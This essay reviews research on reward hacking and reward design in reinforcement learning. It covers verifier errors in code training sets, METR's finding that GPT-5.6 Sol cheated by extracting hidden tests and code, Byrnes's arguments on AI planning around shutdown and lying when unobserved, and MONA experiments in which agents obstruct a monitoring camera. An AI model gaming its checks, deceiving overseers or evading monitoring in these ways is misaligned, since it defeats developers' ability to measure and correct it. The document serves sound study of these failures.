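In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for wrong fixes in the training data of an open coding model. The model's developers had trained it to imitate recorded attempts that passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 of these fixes that differed from the reference fix with the reference by running both on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different results in a situation described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9%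 of the 873 fixes to be wrong. The rates for two other training sets were 5.4% and 2.3%. No person checked these labels, and the estimate for the first set ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which AI reviews were counted.

Some of the wrong fixes look like deliberate attempts to satisfy the tests. One contained a special case for the exact path a test checked. Another detected the random numbers the tests used and returned answers from a stored table, much like the third median program.

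Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

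### When training amplifies an error

An error rate alone does not predict the damage. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction a of wrong answers at random and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

1 − a − b.

If the reward is wrong for 40% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, right answers still earn an average of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. The signal is weaker but still favors right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. Other models are less robust, and one collapsed when the rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

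A verifier error is far more dangerous when the model can trigger it. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems honestly, and the verifier accepts any response that begins with a certain phrase. The model averages a reward of 0.3 by solving problems honestly, but it can get 1 every time by using the phrase. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning. After training against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In a controlled arithmetic experiment, researchers made a checker reward the word "python" whether or not the answer was right. The trained model answered 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker.

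Weak test suites seem to do less harm, at least in small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) fixed the main comparison in advance, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, five times with each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but performance on unseen tasks differed by only 0.20 points.

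About half of the programs that passed the weak tests and failed the extra ones were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as time limits or faults in the extra tests. The share of these false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing errors and did not teach new ones. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but the runs lasted only 400 updates, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

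*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes experiments in which a 4-billion-parameter model was trained against deliberately faulty verifiers while an exact verifier also scored every attempt. Training with one overly lenient verifier led to a lower true score than training on the exact reward in every repeat run. The model exploited a second overly lenient verifier even more.

These results may differ because some errors are easier to reuse than others. A phrase that fools a judge can work on every problem. In the largest group of persistent false positives that Zhang examined, however, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) holds the false positive rate constant, varies how many problems share the same wrong answer, and finds that sharing can either suppress or amplify reward hacking.

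Partial credit does not clearly reduce reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared a reward for passing every test with one proportional to the number passed, and found a negligible difference in eventual hacking.

### Cheating in evaluations and its wider effects

Trained models also exploit the checks used in evaluations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

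In June, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model reliably. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

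METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

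| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Training with the same graders and no check for cheating would reward those attempts in full, just as they get full credit in the last row. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

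Rajan cites Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, for the finding that reward hacking learned in production coding environments can spread to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. Zhang says this effect depends on the model treating its actions as cheating, which it does not do when it makes an ordinary programming mistake. On that view, the median program with stored answers is more worrying than program A, although both earn a reward of 1.

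None of this establishes how often models game their rewards. METR says the cheating rate depends on the prompts and on how the tasks are worded. It also depends heavily on how cheating is counted. Rajan checked 1,344 passing fixes by leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. Another audit of the same benchmark, which used different models, attempts and rules, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined. Detected cheating could also fall because later models learn to avoid detection, which worries METR.

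We also cannot tell from these incidents whether a many-term reward would have done better. METR does not report what reward OpenAI used to train Sol, and nobody has published a matching run with a different reward. Extra penalties for editing test files or reading hidden code might have discouraged the cheating, but they might also have given the model more checks to exploit.

### Repairing verifiers and filtering tasks

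Defenders of outcome rewards reply that these are faults in particular verifiers, which developers can fix, and there is good evidence that such fixes can work. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a verifier that its developers also tried as a training reward. An agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language-model judge and led it to accept failed attempts. The exploit stopped after the developers added a general check on the style of the output.

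Gupta and Joshi report similar successes. In one study, strengthening the graders for tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. In another, researchers found short strings that fooled a judge and trained the judge to reject them. Average false positives during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses seen with the original judge disappeared. A new search still found strings that fooled the improved judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

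Developers can also find bad tasks before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model, ran each against both sets of tests, and flagged 77 of the 250 tasks as having weak tests. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Removing or repairing the flagged tasks would eliminate most of the false positives, although in Zhang's experiment the stronger tests improved the model's ability very little.

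Repairs to tests often introduce new errors. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits. Of the tests that ran properly, 61.9% rejected the correct fix. He therefore recommends running every new test on a known correct solution. Careful human repairs also leave gaps. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to find wrong fixes that would pass, and it found them for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired set.

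Each repair also adds a condition to the verifier. The reward is still a single 0 or 1, but the designer has to anticipate what might go wrong, much as the designer of a many-term reward does. When every condition is required, a program can't make up for failing one test by doing well on another, as it could with a weighted sum. But false negatives accumulate. If each of 100 tests independently rejects a correct program 1% of the time, that program passes all of them only 37% of the time.

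## Which outcome to reward: proposals and objections

A verifier can be free of errors and still check the wrong thing, so someone has to decide which outcome to reward. The best-known advocates of a single reward say little about that decision, because their main claim is about how much an agent can learn from a reward.

### Intelligence from almost any reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They argue that pursuing even a simple goal in a complicated world takes many skills. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. AlphaZero's only reward was the result of each game, yet it learned new openings and when to play safe. A machine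 that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a company.

On this view, the choice of reward matters little for capability, since many different rewards may lead to similar abilities. A machine's abilities are therefore no evidence that its designers chose a good reward; the pebble collector, for example, would be just as capable if nobody had any use for pebbles.

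The hypothesis also supports sparse rewards less than its name suggests. The pebble reward has one term and describes a result, but the machine can collect it without limit, so nothing prevents it from gaining reward by repeating the same loop of actions. Silver and colleagues call intermediate feedback essential for learning over long stretches of experience, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need.

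TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless and criticizes its defenders for repeating it without specific evidence. That is a little harsh, since the defenders cite game-playing systems and robot arms that learned a range of skills from one reward, while conceding that these tasks are far narrower than anything in nature. Another critic, commenting on Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, points out that the same arguments would support the hypothesis that physics is enough. Both claims might be true without helping a designer decide what to reward.

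### A reward that adapts to its user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) repeat that a single signal may be enough for broad capability. But they concede that a system pursuing one signal does not seem reliably steerable towards whatever people want.

Silver and Sutton object to how developers train language models, because a person often judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. They call this human prejudgement, and they think it prevents the system from discovering ideas that the person would not appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure consequences. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and approves it is prejudging, whereas someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is providing a grounded reward.

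The world offers many such signals, including profits, exam results, heart rates and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton sketch a system that chooses among them in two layers:

1. A neural network acts as the reward function. It takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might be the user's exam results.
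2. The user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network so that it selects and combines the signals better.

The main system can then learn a great deal from measurements with only a little human feedback. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for each other and change them when someone exploits them. They add that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

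The fitness reward in this design has many terms, weighted by a network instead of a designer. A single outcome, the user's satisfaction, guides how the network weights them, just as Singh, Lewis and Barto used a fitness function to choose rewards for their simulated agents. The proposal therefore works only as well as the user's satisfaction reflects what people want.

### Five candidate outcomes

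The table assumes a system capable enough to come close to maximising each outcome.

| Outcome | What maximising it would do | What it omits | Time to a verdict | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal test, such as a proof checker | Produce anything the checker accepts | Whether the statement proved is the one that matters | Seconds to hours | Whoever writes the statement or the tests, which may be the system itself |
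| Profit | Anything that earns more than it costs, including fraud that goes unpunished | Harm to people who have no way to charge for it | Months to years | Managers, accountants, or a system with access to the accounts |
| Health measure, such as steps and sleep | Raise the readings, whether or not the person gets healthier | Enjoyment, injuries and anything else the device does not record | Days for readings, decades for lifespan | The wearer, or a system that can reach the device |
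| User satisfaction | Please the user, through good service or flattery | Other people, and effects the user does not notice | Minutes to weeks | The user, or a system that can mislead or pressure the user |
| A person's verdict at the end | Produce results that look good to that person | Whatever the person cannot see or forgets to check | Hours to months | The reviewer, or a system that controls what the reviewer sees |

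Formal tests have the best record. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more using a program that checks proofs. A sound checker rejects a false proof even if it looks persuasive. But few goals can be written as theorems, and no formal test exists for goals such as giving good advice about a divorce.

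A system can earn a reward for profit through far more activities, including ones its designers would forbid. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is trained to make money using a computer and unexpectedly discovers that it can do so by extortion.

For every outcome in the table except the formal test, the measurement depends on a person, a device or a set of accounts. A system that can do more in the world has more ways to change the measurement without improving the outcome. The outcomes closest to what people ultimately want, such as a long life or a lasting business, are also among the slowest to observe.

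### Byrnes's objections to an adaptive reward

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but unlike them, he thinks nobody knows how to steer such systems. His argument is about systems that can plan skilfully in the real world. He was much less worried about the language models of the time, because he thought they got most of their behaviour from imitating human text.

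He begins with the fitness request. If the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, a sufficiently powerful system could score best by forcing the user to exercise endlessly and preventing anyone from switching it off. If "steps" means steps recorded by a tracker, the system could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. A system rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward also included the user's feedback, the system would have a reason to force the user to give good feedback.

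Silver had discussed a similar problem on a DeepMind podcast, using the thought experiment of a machine that turns the world into paperclips. He suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would detect when people became distressed and change what it was optimising, though he said this would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that a designer would still have to define distress in code, and the system could then score well by suppressing whatever signals the code measured.

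The two-layer design does not reassure him. As he understands it, the user has something like a "good" button and a "bad" button, which train a small learner to set the weights on perhaps 100 measurements, though he admits he may have misread a vague description. He calls the possible sets of weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because if they all lead to dangerous behaviour, even a perfect method of choosing among them won't help.

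The conclusion follows if every option is bad, but Byrnes doesn't prove that. He invites people to write down a reward and promises to show how a system could game it. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy can disagree with the true goal somewhere, but not that the disagreement must be disastrous. For a weak system, some options are clearly fine. A fitness app that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise, and some weightings of sleep and steps will produce better advice than others. Byrnes's objection becomes stronger as a system gains more ways to act.

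Silver and Sutton also count on people correcting a bad reward by trial and error. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop, in which developers train a system, switch it off if they dislike what it does, change something and try again. The loop could fix the boat that circled in CoastRunners. Byrnes expects it to keep working for some time but eventually fail, because a good enough planner will plan around the developers' intervention like any other obstacle. Such a planner might behave well until the developers could no longer stop it. Earlier warning signs might not help, because developers would train away each visible failure and conclude that they had solved the problem.

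Byrnes has also argued that rewards based only on behaviour cannot distinguish honesty from not getting caught. Suppose the parcel robot has to report any damage. It loses 1 point each time it reports damage and 10 points if a customer catches it in a false report. One robot always tells the truth. Another lies only when the customer has no way of finding out. Neither ever loses the 10 points, but the second robot loses the 1 point less often, so training favours it. More inspections would give the robot fewer chances to lie undetected, but training would still favour lying in the cases that remained. This problem does not depend on how many terms the reward has.

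One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, and that the solution would help with alignment. Byrnes answered that ordinary debugging would be enough for existing systems. He expected companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon and without new ideas, because he thought lying and cheating were as easy to penalise as wrong answers in mathematics. That now looks too optimistic, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests more than a year later. METR's result also counts against the commenter's suggestion, since OpenAI had built a more capable model without solving reward hacking.

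Byrnes himself considers some other replies. Developers could try to restrain a system that has bad motives, but the system would keep getting better at evading them. They could define the reward more carefully, but he expects the system to move to the nearest remaining loophole. They could also reward short-term results, such as better fitness over the next hour. He accepts that this might remove the incentive for drastic action, but only by giving up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

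### A reward modelled on human social drives

Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, because human brains seem to have one. On his account, the brain learns by reinforcement, with an innate reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He says that in more than 95% of people, it also makes empathy and following social norms rewarding in themselves. These people often behave decently even when they could get away with behaving worse.

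He suggests that these drives respond to thoughts as well as to events. A person can feel proud just from imagining a friend's approval, or feel worse after realising that a friend in another country is suffering. An artificial version would need to base the reward on something inside the system, such as the plan it is considering. In principle, this could distinguish the honest robot from the one that checks whether anyone will find out.

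Nobody has shown that this works. Byrnes says he does not know how the relevant part of the brain's reward function operates and has no good plan for building one. He also expects developers would have to adjust the strength of each drive by trial and error. A system that seemed compassionate in tests might turn out to care about other AI systems and be indifferent to people. Training could also teach the system to think in ways the reader cannot detect, just as penalties for getting caught can teach it to lie more carefully.

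A reward of this kind would depend on how the system reaches its decisions, and the system could receive it many times before producing any result. It would therefore be far from a single sparse reward.

### Separate rewards for separate objectives

*Scalar reward is not enough* proposes keeping the objectives separate instead of combining them into a scalar, or single number. The system would receive a vector, which is a list with one number for each objective, and a utility function, which is a rule for deciding how good each combination of those numbers is.

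One reason is that weighted sums can never select some sensible compromises. Suppose a courier has three possible policies, each scored out of 10 for speed and for care. The customer needs both, so they judge each policy by its lower score.

| Policy | Speed | Care | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Creeping | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Steady | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the steady policy scores 4 whatever w is. Racing scores 10w and creeping scores 10(1 − w). At least one of these is always 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the steady policy best, even though it is the only one the customer would want.

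A single reward can solve this problem if the courier receives it at the end of the trip and it equals the lower of the speed and care scores. Rewarding the final outcome therefore has an advantage over rewarding a weighted sum. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such a reward is possible but object that its sparseness makes learning slow. The best next move may also depend on how well the trip has gone so far, so the courier needs running totals for speed and care. They argue that if it has to track both totals anyway, it should learn from them directly.

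The designer must also decide whether the utility function applies to each trip or to the average of many trips. A courier that tosses a coin between racing and creeping averages 5 for speed and 5 for care, more than the steady courier's 4 and 4, but on every trip one of its scores is 0. A customer with one urgent and fragile parcel should choose the steady courier, while a manager who looks only at annual averages would prefer the coin toss. A system that receives one combined number per trip can learn only the customer's preference, whereas a system that receives the vector of scores can learn either.

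Vector rewards also make it easier to change priorities. When the weights in an ordinary reward change, the system has to learn a new policy from new experience. A system that has learned about each objective separately can prepare policies for many possible priorities and switch between them almost at once. It can also explain a choice, for example by reporting that turning left took a few seconds longer but halved the risk of hitting someone. *Scalar reward is not enough* recommends that people repeatedly review such trade-offs and adjust the utility function, which often requires no retraining.

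A system with a vector reward still has to rank its options, because it can take only one action at a time and must choose some combination of speed and care. After a talk by Vamplew and colleagues in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They concede that their own systems also convert the vector into one number, but the conversion happens inside the system, after it has learned about each objective. People still have to decide how many late parcels count as much as one injured pedestrian, but with a vector reward they can make that decision later and revise it.

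Learning from vector rewards has other limits. Vamplew and colleagues say that adding safety objectives would make a machine like the pebble collector less dangerous, but the theorem on omitted attributes still applies to any attribute nobody thought to list. The method usually takes more computing, especially with many objectives, and its algorithms for large problems are less developed. Vamplew and colleagues estimated in their post that the method made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

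### When a correct reward teaches the wrong goal

A designer could choose the right outcome, measure it perfectly and still get a system with the wrong goal. Training shows only that the system's behaviour earned reward in the situations it met, and many different goals could have produced that behaviour. A system that learned a wrong goal may act badly in a new situation. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from reward hacking, in which the unwanted behaviour earns a high reward.

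Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent rewarded for one outcome can learn to pursue another. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The agents still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters, so they had kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

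CoinRun's reward is a single term given once for the correct result, but during training it did not distinguish seeking the coin from seeking the right-hand wall. Extra reward terms would have helped only if they made that distinction. Changing the training levels worked better. Agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers had placed it at random in even a small share of those levels. The robot in the inverse reward design study had a similar problem with lava because its training maps contained none.

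Byrnes describes how this might happen in a system that plans. Such a system usually compares plans by the reward a learned value function predicts for them. Training makes the predictions accurate in familiar situations, but a new plan may lead to an unfamiliar one. The actual reward corrects the prediction only after the system has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to change the reward function.

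His clearest example comes from people. Many refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would feel rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an alcohol problem take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. Most of us would approve, but a designer who relies on the reward function to control a system has reason to worry if the system can do the same.

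*Scalar reward is not enough* points out that evolution favours a single outcome, reproduction, yet animals pursue food, water, sex and company, and need not have an internal goal of reproducing. Selecting for one outcome can therefore produce a system with many goals, none of which is that outcome.

The CoinRun agents were small, their mistake was harmless, and the researchers knew which feature to vary. It is much less clear how to vary training for a system that will meet situations its designers have not imagined.

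### Judging early or waiting for results

A delivery company could reward its robot for a photograph of an intact box on the doorstep, for the customer's rating the next day, or for the customer still using the service 90 days later. The last is closest to what the company wants but takes by far the longest to arrive, and the first two are proxies.

Silver and Sutton favour basing rewards on consequences rather than early judgements, although they accept that some consequences take a long time to appear. For example, a new drug has to go through trials however quickly an AI system designs it. They suggest that such delays could naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves.

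Waiting longer also gives the system more time to interfere with how the outcome is measured. A tutoring system judged by an exam in June has until June to find out who marks the exam and try to influence them. A late outcome is a better measure than an early one only if the system does not interfere with the measurement.

Early judgement fails differently, because people often predict consequences poorly. A user who rates advice immediately may reward flattery. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that reviewers see a simulation of the advice's consequences before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this addresses flattery but warn that feedback based on outcomes can encourage a system to manipulate those outcomes over several steps. The better choice depends on whether a task is more at risk from reviewers' poor foresight or from the system's influence over the outcome.

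### Rewarding approval instead of distant results

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose early judgement and tried to make it safe for long tasks. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the whole return that follows it. MONA judges it by

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. Rewarding approval is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero and adding a term for the overseer's foresight. The overseer has to judge each action without seeing how it turns out. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

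The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more actions together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone. In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

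Here is how the two methods would compare a thorough set of tests with a trivial one, using made-up scores:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total used by ordinary training | Amount MONA uses to judge the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier, while MONA doesn't favour either set. The real results followed this pattern in ten training runs per method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests with the same answer every time. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs, even though both methods used the same reward at each step.

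MONA would not have helped if trivial tests had scored higher in the first step. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this subtly affected what the model learned.

A reward meant to be collected only once can be collected again if the agent can disable the safeguard that enforces the limit. In another experiment, an agent on a small grid with two blocks gets +1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in, which should limit the agent to one reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera's view and then pushed both into the hole. Without discounting, the second reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and did not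 obstruct the camera.

The researchers then made the approval less accurate. The agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with large errors the researchers could find a planning length at which it completed the task without blocking the camera.

MONA protects against multi-step reward hacking only if approval does not depend on results. In a loan-application task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed model went on to achieve after each step, and the hacking returned. This directly challenges Silver and Sutton's preference for grounded rewards.

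An overseer can approve actions without observing their results, using rules that restrict the system to different degrees. The most cautious rule is to approve an action only if the overseer could use it to finish the task personally. A looser rule is to approve any action whose usefulness the overseer can understand. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on whether the plan will score well. This would allow cleverer plans, but traders who noticed an exploit might bet on its success without telling anyone.

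The main drawback is weaker performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because an overseer would not have approved it. In Go this would hurt performance with no benefit, since the reward measures exactly what the designers want. Where the reward may be wrong, a move that nobody understands could be brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

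MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. The programming model could still store the expected answers in its program, and a chatbot could still flatter the user in a single reply. Developers would need to divide a task into steps small enough to judge accurately. The method also doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid harmful long-term plans, because the system may have learned to make them in some other way.

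The experiments were small, with only two steps in each language-model task and a toy grid for the longer task. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still watch for reward hacking and correct it. They presented MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting because he expects general-purpose AI to need long-term goals. He regrets that limitation because he agrees that strategies nobody understands are dangerous. Silver and Sutton see discovering such strategies as one of the main benefits of learning from experience.

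MONA can also be set between these views. Training can count the rewards from the next few steps, rather than only the immediate reward, and use approval for everything after that. In the grid experiment, counting more steps generally improved performance but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.
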